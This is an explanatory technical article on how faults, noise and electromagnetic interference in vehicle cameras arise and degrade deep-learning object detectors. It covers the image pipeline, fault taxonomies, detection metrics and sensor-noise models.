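# Sensor corruption, electromagnetic interference and transient faults in vehicle cameras, and their effects on deep-learning detectors

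## How a vehicle camera makes the image that a detector reads

Driver-assistance and automated-driving systems use camera images of the road to find lane markings, traffic signs, other vehicles and people. They normally do this with an object detector, a deep neural network that takes in a digital image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The image can be damaged before it reaches the network. Dirt may cover the lens, a pixel may die, electromagnetic interference (unwanted voltage or current that electromagnetic fields induce in a circuit) may disturb the signal, or a chip may briefly miscalculate. The detector processes a damaged image the same way as a sound one, and its output ordinarily includes no warning of the damage.

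The harm a disturbance does depends a good deal on where it enters the pipeline, so this section follows a single frame from the scene to the detector's list of bounding boxes.

### From the scene to the raw values

Most forward-facing cameras sit behind the windscreen, so light from the road passes through the glass and then the camera's lens. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci divide the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image signal processor, and rate the lens as the part with the greatest effect on picture quality. The image sensor, behind the lens, is a silicon chip with a grid of photodiodes, often several million. During the exposure, each photodiode collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it.

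A photodiode measures brightness and cannot tell colours apart. To get colour, manufacturers lay a tiny filter over each one, most often in the Bayer pattern, a two-by-two cell of one red, two green and one blue filter that repeats across the whole chip:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | R | G | R | G |
| Row 2 | G | B | G | B |
| Row 3 | R | G | R | G |
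| Row 4 | G | B | G | B |

Half the pixels measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. The car industry also uses variants. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the image pipeline in autonomous vehicles, mentions RCCC and RCCB sensors, in which C stands for a clear pixel that responds to light of every colour.

Some photodiodes never receive light. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe these "optically black" pixels as identical to the others except for an opaque cover. They would output zero in an ideal sensor, but thermal noise in the electronics of a real one produces a small offset, which the black pixels measure.

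The next step is readout, in which an analogue-to-digital converter turns each row's charges into numbers. Most vehicle cameras use CMOS sensors, which often have a rolling shutter that exposes the rows one after another instead of all at once, so one row is still collecting light while the previous row is read out. As *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) illustrates, an upright object that moves sideways during readout comes out slanted, because each row records it at a slightly different position. If readout takes 30 milliseconds, a van that crosses at 20 metres per second travels 60 centimetres between the first row and the last. Calibration cannot easily remove the slant, because the correction would require an estimate of how both the camera and the scene moved during the frame.

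Circuits on the sensor chip may then correct defective pixels, crop the picture, compress its range of tones and remove some noise. According to Kühr and colleagues, automotive sensors also often have a high dynamic range, so they capture very bright and very dark areas in one picture. They do this with several light-sensitive elements per pixel or by merging exposures with different settings. These steps vary by manufacturer, and even the "raw" data from a vehicle camera can already have gone through a fair amount of processing.

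Finally, the sensor sends the pixel values row by row as a serial stream. A typical interface is CSI-2, a MIPI Alliance standard. Over longer distances, proprietary serial links carry the same data through a coaxial cable.

Because the rows travel in sequence, a longer disturbance affects a taller band of the image. If 1,000 rows take 30 milliseconds, each row takes 30 microseconds, so a 0.3-millisecond disturbance on the cable can affect about ten neighbouring rows and leave the rest of the frame intact. Horizontal bands are therefore an expected sign of a problem in readout or on the link, whereas a smear on the lens makes a patch whose shape is unrelated to the rows.

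### From raw values to a colour picture

At the other end of the cable an image signal processor (ISP), which may be hardware or software, turns the raw values into a finished picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the usual steps in approximate order:

1. Black-level correction subtracts the offset that the sensor produces in darkness.
2. Defective-pixel correction replaces dead or noisy pixels, typically with a value interpolated from their neighbours.
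3. Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure.
4. White balance scales the red, green and blue channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral under the light of the scene.
5. Colour correction converts the camera's own colours to a standard colour space.
6. Gamma correction re-encodes the brightness values, which up to this point are proportional to the light.

The pipeline also includes sharpening and noise reduction, the latter at a point that varies. *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes sharpening as selectively amplifying fine detail, which will include any noise left by earlier steps. The ISP usually stores the result with fewer bits per pixel than the raw data, and it may scale, crop or compress the image before the network receives it.

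Demosaicing matters most for understanding damage because it supplies two thirds of the colour values in the picture. The simplest method averages the nearest pixels of the missing colour. If the green pixels above, below, left and right of the red pixel in row 3, column 3 of the grid above all read 100, the ISP enters 100 as the red pixel's green value. If the one above is dead and reads 0, and no earlier step has corrected it, the average drops to 75, and the red pixel ends up the wrong colour even though its own photodiode works. A dead red pixel does more damage. Red filters are so sparse that simple averaging carries the bad value into all eight surrounding pixels, producing a three-by-three block of false colour. The camera model in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) uses a more accurate interpolation that also draws on the other colour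 channels. This gives better pictures from sound data, but it can also spread an error from one channel to another.

The ISP determines each raw value's filter colour from its row and column alone. When rows go missing in transmission, the colours no longer match their positions and, as Zhang and colleagues note, strips of false colour appear.

Damage can in principle spread further than this. Automatic white balance calculates its gains from the image, and Kühr and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which software uses the finished image to set the sensor's exposure and gain. A large enough blemish could therefore shift the colour of a whole frame or the brightness of later frames.

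### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday language. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the actual or supposed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the service departs from correct service.

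In a camera, a photodiode that has stopped working is a fault, and the wrong number it puts into the raw data is an error. If the ISP replaces that number with a good estimate, the camera does not fail. If the camera outputs a picture with a false spot in it, it has failed in the strict sense, however slightly. Avižienis and colleagues add that one component's failure appears as an external fault to the next component. For the detector, the spoiled picture is therefore the fault, the wrong values inside the network are errors, and the missed pedestrian is the failure. Two test reports can use the same word for different events because they draw the boundary of the system in different places.

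The functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, has similar definitions. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* reproduces a version that defines a failure as the loss or reduction of an element's ability to perform a function "as required". This is stronger than "as specified", because a camera that meets its specification can still fail if the specification is wrong.

ISO 26262 also sorts faults by how long they last, according to FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated-driving terms. A permanent fault, such as a dead photodiode, stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes, sometimes because a component is close to breaking down. For example, a cracked solder joint in the camera's connector might lose contact only on rough roads. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) notes that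 intermittent faults are often early signs of a permanent one. A transient fault disappears without lasting damage to the hardware, as when a charged particle flips one bit in the memory that holds a frame and the next frame overwrites it.

Writers outside the car industry use "transient" and "intermittent" more loosely. Avižienis and colleagues class both transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design faults as "intermittent", and *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) gives interference between neighbouring signal lines as an example of an intermittent fault. In the automotive sense, a single burst of interference that spoils a few image rows but leaves the camera unharmed is a transient fault.

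### Scoring the boxes

Detectors miss objects even in clean images, so measuring the effect of a fault requires comparing scores on damaged and clean images, often as a ratio.

To produce such a score, testers compare the detector's boxes with boxes people have drawn around the real objects. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, although the detector's box still covers half of the true box. A common IoU threshold for counting a box as correct is 0.5, which *The Pascal Visual Object Classes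 Challenge* gives for an influential series of detection contests.

Once every box counts as correct or false, two fractions follow. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. They pull against each other, because a system that accepts boxes of lower confidence finds more objects and also raises more false alarms. Average precision (AP) combines them over all possible confidence thresholds. Suppose a small test set contains four pedestrians, and a detector returns five boxes, here in order of confidence:

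| Confidence | Box correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the average, over all recall levels from 0 to 1, of the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. Up to a recall of 0.5, the best precision is 1. Between 0.5 and 0.75 it is 0.75, and above a recall of 0.75 it is 0 because the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.69. If damage to the images makes the detector miss the third pedestrian too, AP drops to 0.50.

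Benchmarks differ in how finely they sample recall. KITTI, a widely used set of road scenes recorded from a car, went from eleven recall levels to forty in October 2019, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. The change makes little difference in the example (0.682 against 0.688), but KITTI scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

Each class of object has its own AP, and the mAP is the mean over classes. A detector with an AP of 0.69 for pedestrians and 0.85 for cars has an mAP of 0.77. In mAP50, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Some benchmarks also average over stricter thresholds, which lowers the mAP for the same detector.

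These scores reflect danger poorly. Missing a pedestrian lowers recall by the same amount whether the pedestrian is 8 or 80 metres away, and whether they are on the pavement or in the car's path. Some benchmarks group objects by the height of their boxes, a rough proxy for distance, but this ignores where the car is heading. AP also depends only on the order of the confidences. If a corruption halved every confidence in the table, AP would stay at 0.69, but a car that discards boxes below 0.5 would lose every pedestrian detection.

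Recall also doesn't reflect when the misses occur. If a camera films one pedestrian for 30 seconds at 30 frames per second, and a detector misses the pedestrian in 90 of the 900 frames, recall is 0.9 however the misses are distributed. If they are isolated, each gap lasts a thirtieth of a second, and software that tracks objects from frame to frame can probably bridge it. If they are consecutive, the detector loses the pedestrian for three seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 42 metres. Ceccarelli and Secci measured AP on altered KITTI images, then also simulated failures in the front camera of a simulated car, whose driving software processes successive frames and acts on the results.

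## Listing what can go wrong with the camera

Comparing damaged images with clean ones covers only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include. Testers therefore start by listing possible causes, and two methods are common. Engineers can go through the camera's parts and ask how each might fail, or they can start from everything that varies in and around the car and work out how it affects the image. The two lists differ more than one might expect.

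### Part by part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established method in reliability engineering. As Ceccarelli and Secci describe it, an engineer identifies the ways each part can fail, confirms the causes and effects, ranks the failures by risk (a combination of probability and severity), and then acts on the riskiest.

They divided a front-facing camera into five parts, applied the method to each, and then searched the literature for anything they had missed. This produced 26 named failures. Fourteen involve the lens, and seven of those can also affect the camera body. Six arise in the ISP, four in the image sensor, one in the Bayer filter, and one, electrical overload, only in the body.

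Each failure has a short formula of the form NAME(component, input, output): effect. The input and output are those of the failing component, and can be light, raw data, a finished image or nothing. The effect describes the camera as a whole, which delivers either an altered image or none. Two examples:

- DEAPIX(image sensor, light, raw): altered image
- COND(lens, light, light): altered image

With a dead pixel, the sensor still receives light and outputs raw data, but one value is wrong, which leaves a defect in the finished image. Condensation on the lens still lets light through but adds halos. Condensation also has an entry for the camera body, where the output is "none" and the effect is "no image", because moisture in the electronics can stop the camera altogether. The difference matters to testers because software can detect a missing image far more easily than an altered one.

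The descriptions behind the formulas give physical causes. Gravel thrown up by another car can scratch or break the lens, and salty coastal air can corrode the housing until water gets in. The beam of a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, can permanently damage an image sensor and leave bright lines across the picture. Dirt can also settle on the inner lenses, where a driver can't wipe it off.

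Some entries apply more to a photographer's camera than to a car's, such as a faulty shutter or diaphragm, a broken vibration-reduction unit, and heat that evaporates the lubricant in a zoom lens. Forward-facing car cameras typically have a fixed-focus lens and an electronic shutter, so a tester can rule out most of these causes by checking the data sheet. The effects (blur, or a picture that is too dark or too bright) stay on the list because other causes produce them too.

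A more serious weakness is that FMEA covers only the parts in the drawing the engineer starts from. Here the drawing leaves out the windscreen, power supply and cable, so the 26 failures do not include windscreen distortion, electromagnetic interference or the loss of part of a frame. Adding those three parts would fill these gaps. The list also omits flickering LED traffic signs, and adding parts would not fix that, because a camera can film such a sign wrongly when none of its parts has failed.

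### Starting from what varies

*Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li et al., 2022) uses a parameter diagram instead, extending to cameras a framework that *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, 2020) applied to LiDAR. A parameter diagram shows the system as a box, with the intended input on one side and the intended output on the other. Around the box, the engineer writes the settings that the designers control and the noise factors that they don't. A noise factor is anything inside or outside the camera that makes its output differ from the intended output. It need not be a fault, since a curved windscreen can distort the image even when the camera meets its specification.

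Li and colleagues identified 30 noise factors in five groups, which work as prompts for the search:

- Piece-to-piece variation means differences between cameras of the same model, such as a lens that sits slightly off-centre.
- Change over time covers wear and ageing, for instance adhesive that slowly lets the lens move.
- Usage is what owners do with the car. Some never replace their wiper blades.
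- Environment includes weather, light, temperature and road dirt.
- System interaction covers the effects of other equipment in the car, such as electrical noise from a motor.

For each factor, they recorded the effect on pixel intensity, pixel position, frame rate and dropped frames. Dirt mainly changes intensity, while a distorting windscreen mainly changes position because it bends the light. The entries for frame rate and dropped frames help engineers consider problems that no single image would reveal.

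The flickering sign fits into this scheme as an environmental factor. LED lamps are often pulsed, and Image Engineering's *Automotive Camera Systems*, a page by a maker of camera test equipment, describes a traffic sign that is lit in one picture and dark in the next. Suppose a lamp pulses 100 times a second and is on for 2 of every 10 milliseconds. It looks steadily lit to a person, but a camera in bright daylight might expose for only 1 millisecond. Even though both the lamp and the camera are working as designed, an exposure that starts at a random moment will miss the pulse entirely seven times out of ten.

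Image sensors are particularly sensitive to noise on the supply line of their analogue circuits, according to Texas Instruments' *Image Quality Issues in Automotive Camera Modules* (2020). The paper attributes this noise to electromagnetic interference, coupling through the chip's substrate, heat, and ripple, the small periodic variation that a voltage converter leaves in its output. Good circuit and board design can greatly reduce all of these except ripple, and the company recommends power supplies that strongly suppress it. Texas Instruments sells power-supply chips, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation, but its list of noise sources is a useful check on an FMEA whose only electrical entry is an overload.

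Li and colleagues single out obstruction and windscreen distortion as omnipresent and independent of each other. When they simulated the two together, the loss of detection performance was not the sum of the separate losses. A tester therefore can't work out the effect of a combination from tests of single causes. Testing every combination is hardly practical either, as 30 factors already make 435 pairs. Testers could reasonably start with causes that tend to occur together. On a cold, damp morning, for example, condensation and a low sun are both likely, so the same image may contain both haze and flare.

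### One speck of dust

Dust on the image sensor is one example of how the procedures differ. The FMEA lists it as SPOTS(image sensor, light, raw): altered image. Ceccarelli and Secci describe small, mostly round shadows, visible against light colours, and explain that particles can get into the camera during servicing.

To place the dust in a parameter diagram, an engineer would first have to decide how it got there. In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for the parts supplier Valeo, describe it as a production defect, a "blemish" caused by a particle trapped on the sensor in the factory. This would put it under piece-to-piece variation, whereas dust that entered later through a worn seal would be a change over time. In both cases, the dust lowers the intensity of a fixed group of pixels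 but does not affect their position, the frame rate or the number of dropped frames.

The classification matters because it determines who can do something about the dust. If particles get in during assembly, the factory can inspect every camera and reject the bad ones, but this inspection won't find particles that get in during repairs. Augustine and colleagues ask how large and how dark a blemish must be before a camera has to be scrapped, since the limit should catch poor cameras without wasting good ones.

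Researchers also disagree about whether sensor dust needs its own test. Ceccarelli and Secci judged its effect similar to that of dirt on the lens and simulated only the dirt. Augustine and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the two together, and basic optics partly supports them. Dust on the sensor lies close to the plane where the image is in focus, so it casts a fairly compact shadow. Dirt on the windscreen is far out of focus and spreads into a larger, fainter patch. Testing with one kind of patch may therefore reveal little about the effect of the other.

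### Sorting by root cause

A more recent paper, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), adds several faults that both procedures can miss. It reviews the literature on cameras, LiDAR and radar and sorts the faults of all three by root cause into five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults, the last being combinations of the others. Possenti and colleagues also published software that simulates the faults, with 41 routines for cameras.

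For cameras, the most useful additions are data and timing faults. Data packets can go missing, frames can arrive in the wrong order or with the wrong time stamp, and a crash in the driver software can stop transmission. Many of these faults can't be seen in a single picture. In one routine, the camera delivers images that look normal but are up to eight frames old, a delay of 0.8 seconds at the recordings' ten frames per second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres in that time.

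Calibration faults can be just as hard to see. Vibration and ageing may slowly turn the camera in its mount, and a shock or a repair can turn it abruptly. If the camera has turned by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead will appear almost 90 centimetres to one side of their true position. The AP of a detector that draws boxes in the image might not change, because the testers draw their reference boxes on the same displaced image.

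Possenti and colleagues also reclassify some of the older entries. Ceccarelli and Secci assign blur to the lens and uncorrected lens distortion to the ISP. The newer taxonomy treats both as calibration faults, although blur from a broken vibration-reduction unit remains a hardware fault. It also moves dust on the sensor to the environmental category, a poor fit for particles sealed in at the factory. The lists differ because the earlier one groups faults by affected part and the newer one by origin, so the changes don't show that the earlier list was wrong. A tester will want to record the affected part and the origin in separate columns.

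The origin of a problem also affects which safety standard applies. ISO 26262, which defines fault and failure, covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, or SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental ones under ISO 21448. They acknowledge that some cases, such as misalignment due to ageing, could fall under either. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards.

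The taxonomy's entry for interference covers LiDAR and radar but not cameras, and it has no entry for flickering lamps. Its synergistic faults were derived by combining single faults on paper, so they are plausible but may not have been seen on a road. The accompanying software offers four severity levels, from "mild" to "extreme". These are not calibrated against damaged hardware, so "severe" dirt in the simulation doesn't correspond to any known amount of dirt on real glass.

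### A merged list

The table below combines the two lists of faults and adds causes missing from both. Windscreen distortion comes from Li and colleagues, flicker and heat-related loss of focus from Image Engineering, and supply noise from Texas Instruments. Interference that causes lost image rows comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on signal injection. The last column uses the ISO 26262 terms for duration somewhat loosely, because mud and sunshine are not faults as that standard defines them. Several of the durations are judgements, and a particular camera may behave differently.

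| Cause | Part affected | Visible effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen distortion | Windscreen | Objects displaced, stretched or slightly blurred, by an amount that varies across the picture | Permanent |
| Soiling with mud, dust or insects | Windscreen or outer lens | Blurred, partly opaque patches in a fixed place | Permanent until cleaned |
| Raindrops or ice | Windscreen or outer lens | Small distorting spots, or large frosted areas | Transient |
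| Condensation | Windscreen or lens | Haze, halos and low contrast | Transient; intermittent if moisture stays in the housing |
| Flare | Lens | A line of coloured spots, or a washed-out area | Transient |
| Flickering LED lamps | None; the pulses and the exposure don't coincide | A lit sign or signal is dark in some frames | Intermittent |
| Scratched or broken lens | Lens | Fixed lines or more complicated patterns | Permanent |
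| Heat | Lens, sensor or camera body | Blur, more noise, or no image | Transient; permanent if it damages a part |
| Ageing, vibration or shock | Lens or mount | Gradual blur, or a shifted view | Permanent |
| Dust on the sensor | Image sensor | Small round shadows | Permanent |
| Dead pixel | Image sensor | Dark or bright dots, sometimes with false colour around them | Permanent |
| Laser damage | Image sensor | Bright horizontal or vertical lines | Permanent |
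| Supply noise | Analogue supply of the sensor | Grain or faint bands | Intermittent; permanent if the design is at fault |
| Electromagnetic interference | Sensor readout or data link | Noise, missing rows or colour stripes | Transient |
| Failed processing step | ISP | A mosaic pattern, coloured fringes or untreated noise | Any of the three |
| Partial or complete frame loss | Data link or camera software | Part of the picture missing, or a gap in the sequence | Transient or intermittent |
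| Late or misordered frames | Camera software | None in a single picture | Transient or intermittent |
| Crashed driver program | Camera software | No picture, or the last one repeated | Permanent until restart |
| Water in the housing, or electrical overload | Camera body | Usually no picture | Permanent |

The table contains fewer distinct effects than causes. Heat, ageing and a badly assembled lens can all produce blur, and one simulation may cover all three. Ceccarelli and Secci cut their own list from 26 failures to 15 before testing any detectors. They merged two with similar failures, and left out three that produce no image and three, including salt damage, that can alter the picture in too many ways to simulate. They dropped lens distortion because it didn't apply to the pictures they were using, and the last two because they believed them very rare in vehicles.

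Merging is sensible to save computing time, but it can hide differences in duration. Blur from a hot lens may be gone by the evening, while blur from a loose lens will persist on every drive until someone repairs it. A tester who merges the two should still record both causes.

### How often the faults occur

Ceccarelli and Secci did not rank the failures by risk, a step that gives an FMEA much of its practical value. They explain that they had no reference data for credible ratings. They partly made up for this by measuring how the failures affect detectors, but these measurements cover only the severity of a failure, not its probability.

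An invented example shows how much the ranking of faults depends on how often each one occurs. Suppose ice lowers a detector's AP by 40 points and is present for 0.1 per cent of driving time, while light soiling lowers it by 5 points and is present for 2 per cent. Averaged over all driving time, ice lowers AP by 0.04 points and soiling by 0.1, so soiling ranks first. If ice were present for 0.5 per cent of the time, its average effect would be 0.2 points and it would rank first instead. Without field data, a tester cannot tell which ranking is right.

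Tests on real sensors generally measure the effect of a condition once it is present. For example, AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) compared a dirty windscreen with simulated rain. How often the condition occurs in ordinary driving requires a separate measurement. TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026) describes a British project that tested cameras, radar and LiDAR from 2023 to 2025 in laboratories, in the field and on proving grounds to identify the noise factors that affect them. Even field recordings can give a misleading frequency. The same project ran winter test campaigns, according to TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026), and a winter campaign is likely to contain far more snow and road salt than an average year on the road, so its share of damaged frames would overstate the yearly rate.

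A usable rate also needs the right unit. For dust sealed in at the factory, this is the number of affected cameras per million built. For a crashed driver program, it might be events per thousand hours of operation. A single worldwide figure for soiling would mean little, because soiling depends heavily on season, region and the owner's habits. Counting soiling events also requires a threshold, such as dirt covering more than 5 per cent of the picture, because almost every windscreen carries some dirt.

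Workshop and warranty records probably over-represent permanent faults. A mechanic can find a cracked lens weeks after it broke, but not a burst of interference that spoiled three frames or condensation that cleared before the driver reached the workshop. To count these transient faults, the car would have to log them as they happen, and it can only log those its software detects.

Until such data are available, researchers will have to rely on judgements of rarity instead of rates, and those judgements can go out of date. Ceccarelli and Secci left out two failures as very rare, including the bright lines that LiDAR lasers leave on a sensor. The frequency of this failure depends on how many LiDAR-equipped vehicles a camera meets, which varies between markets and can change over the life of a car.

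## Modelling sensor noise and defective pixels

Every frame contains some sensor noise, so engineers don't have to estimate how often it occurs. Its strength varies with light, exposure time and chip temperature. They model this dependence with a short equation whose parameters they can measure on a test bench.

### Counting electrons

The equation works in electrons, since light and heat both release them in the photodiode. For pixels under steady, even light, the variance of the count is

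variance = S + D + R² + (p × S)²

and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is S divided by the square root of the variance. The European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), derives the first three terms in standard 1288, its method for characterising cameras.

- S is the signal, the average number of electrons that light releases during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. This "photon shot noise" comes from the light itself, and even a perfect sensor would record it.
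- D is the dark charge, the average number of electrons that heat releases. It also follows a Poisson distribution. Black-level correction subtracts the average but leaves the fluctuation around it.
- R is the read noise, the standard deviation of the error that the readout circuits add, whatever the signal.
- p is the pixel-response variation, the spread in sensitivity between pixels. Gilroy (2016), in *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, a master's dissertation written at Valeo, puts it at generally below 1 per cent.

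The variances add because the sources are independent. EMVA also counts the error from rounding to whole grey levels, which is usually small.

Consider a dim pixel, perhaps on a pedestrian's dark coat at night, with 100 electrons of signal, 20 of dark charge, a read noise of 3 and a p of 0.5 per cent. The variance is 100 + 20 + 9 + 0.25 = 129.25, so the noise is 11.4 electrons and the SNR is 8.8, or 18.9 decibels. If heat raises the dark charge to 640, the variance becomes 749.25 and the SNR falls to about 3.7 (11.3 decibels), although the coat reflects as much light as before. The same sensor at other brightnesses gives:

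| Signal (electrons) | SNR with a dark charge of 20 | SNR with a dark charge of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 30.8 | 24.4 |
| 10,000 | 89.3 | 87.2 |

Heat therefore does most of its harm in the shadows and hardly affects the bright parts of the picture.

Going from 20 to 640 electrons takes five doublings. The previous release of EMVA's standard assumed that dark current, the dark charge per second, doubles with every fixed step in temperature:

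I(T) = I_ref × 2^((T − T_ref) / T_d)

Here I_ref is the dark current at a reference temperature T_ref, and T_d is the temperature rise that doubles the dark current, which engineers measure for each sensor. If T_d were 8 degrees, for example, a rise of 40 degrees would double the dark current five times. The current release drops the formula because many modern CMOS sensors do not follow it, and presents only the measured curve. Testers therefore need data for the particular sensor to simulate a hot camera. Dark charge also grows in proportion to exposure time, so the long exposures used in night driving increase it.

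The last term in the equation, unlike the others, stays the same from frame to frame. A pixel that is 0.5 per cent too sensitive is too sensitive in every picture. Differences in average dark charge between pixels, which the equation leaves out, also stay the same. Many engineers call these differences "fixed-pattern noise", a name EMVA considers misleading for something that doesn't vary in time. *Physen-Noise2Noise* (2026) makes the same distinction in its simulated data, drawing new photon, dark-current and read noise for each frame but keeping the map of average dark current and the row and column patterns fixed.

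A simulation that redraws all the noise for every frame, including the fixed pattern, can overstate the performance of a system that combines several frames. Averaging 16 frames of a still scene cuts the random noise to a quarter but leaves the fixed pattern unchanged. The fixed pattern can be considerable in bright areas. It equals the photon noise at 40,000 electrons when p is 0.5 per cent, and at 10,000 electrons when p is 1 per cent.

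### Hot, dead and flickering pixels

Some pixels differ so much from the average that testers treat them as defects. A hot pixel has a much higher dark current than its neighbours and appears as a bright dot, especially in long exposures on a warm chip. A dead pixel fails to collect charge or pass it on. A flickering pixel jumps between two or more levels, an effect called random telegraph noise. *Progress on the radiation tolerance of CMOS Monolithic Active Pixel Sensors* (2019) attributes the jumps to a flaw in the silicon that catches and releases a single electron. Manufacturing or radiation can cause the flaw. *Scientific CMOS sensors in Astronomy* (2023) reports that the jumps occurred in an astronomy camera regardless of exposure time and temperature, so a model that makes every defect depend on temperature will miss them.

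Hot pixels accumulate even in a sensor that nobody uses. Theuwissen (2005), in *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors*, traced most of the brighter ones to cosmic rays. He kept sensors on a shelf in Belgium for four years, compared dark images taken at least six weeks apart, and found new permanent bright spots. Changing the packaging materials made no difference, nor did 3 millimetres of lead. He then moved the sensors around:

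- A return flight to Tokyo, about a day in the air, produced as many new spots as 100 days on the shelf.
- An 80-day return voyage by ship produced no more than the shelf did.
- Three months in a laboratory 3,450 metres up in the Alps raised the rate about tenfold for bright spots and fivefold for faint ones.
- Storage 250 metres underground cut the rate of bright spots by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

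Theuwissen identified neutrons as the likely cause by comparing these figures with the composition of cosmic rays. Neutrons are 9 times as common at the Alpine laboratory as in his Belgian town and 118 times as common at flight altitude, close to the increases in hot spots. Protons and electrons increase far more, and muons far less. The faint spots hardly declined underground, so they probably have another cause, such as a slow rise in dark current. He tested only CCDs, an older type of sensor, but expected the same effect in CMOS sensors because the neutrons damage the silicon itself. His test conditions, 60 °C and a 20-millisecond exposure, are fairly close to those of a car camera in summer.

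Defects are more common in sensors with smaller pixels. In *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013) fitted a power law to the number of defects per unit of sensor area. For CMOS sensors, this density varies with pixel size to the power of −3.07 and with the square root of the gain. Halving the pixel size therefore raises the density 8.4 times. If the number of pixels stays the same, the chip has a quarter of the area and about twice as many defects. The group studied consumer cameras, so the exact rate may differ for automotive sensors.

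Defective-pixel correction, on the sensor or in the ISP, hides many of these defects. The camera in *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) corrects any pixel that exceeds the average of its neighbours by a set percentage. *Evaluation of scientific CMOS sensors for sky survey applications* (2019) found corrected pixels in another camera by looking for pixels that always equalled the mean of their neighbours. They made up 0.02 per cent of the sensor, which would be 400 pixels in a two-megapixel camera. On the road, a threshold rule like the first camera's can also remove a distant lamp, because a lamp that lights a single pixel can look exactly like a defect. A higher threshold would preserve the lamp but leave more of the mildly hot pixels uncorrected.

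Later processing can also enlarge a defect that the filter misses. During demosaicing, a single defective red pixel can discolour a three-by-three block. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019) report in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* that when two defects fall in the same five-by-five block, demosaicing and JPEG compression can spread the damage over 16 by 16 pixels. They calculated that a 20-megapixel camera has a 4 per cent chance of such a pair with only 128 hot pixels. With 4-micrometre pixels, it might reach that number in 3.2 years at ISO 3200 or 1.4 years at ISO 6400.

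A realistic simulation should therefore insert the defects into the raw data, before the correction step. It should also choose their positions once per simulated camera, since a hot pixel stays in the same place. Thomas (2022) notes in *Detection and Analysis of Single Event Upsets in Noisy Digital Imagers* that cosmic radiation also causes transient spikes, which need new positions each time.

### Bands from the power supply

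Row noise appears as horizontal bands, and Gilroy explains how an unsteady supply voltage produces them. Before each exposure, the sensor charges the photodiode to a set voltage, and light then drains it. The sensor measures brightness by the drop in voltage, so a disturbance in the starting voltage looks like a change in the light. Most CMOS sensors reset and sample all the pixels of a row together, which gives the whole row the same error. The next row follows slightly later, when the supply voltage may be different.

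The width of the bands depends on how the ripple's frequency compares with the line frequency, which is the number of rows the sensor reads per second. At 30 frames per second and 1,000 rows per frame, the line frequency is 30 kilohertz. Ripple at exactly 30 kilohertz is at the same point in its cycle at every row, so the picture may become brighter or darker overall but has no bands. At 30.3 kilohertz, the pattern repeats every 100 rows, producing ten broad bands. At 45 kilohertz, halfway between two multiples of the line frequency, alternate rows are brighter and darker. Gilroy considers broad bands the most noticeable to people, but that doesn't establish which width harms a detector most.

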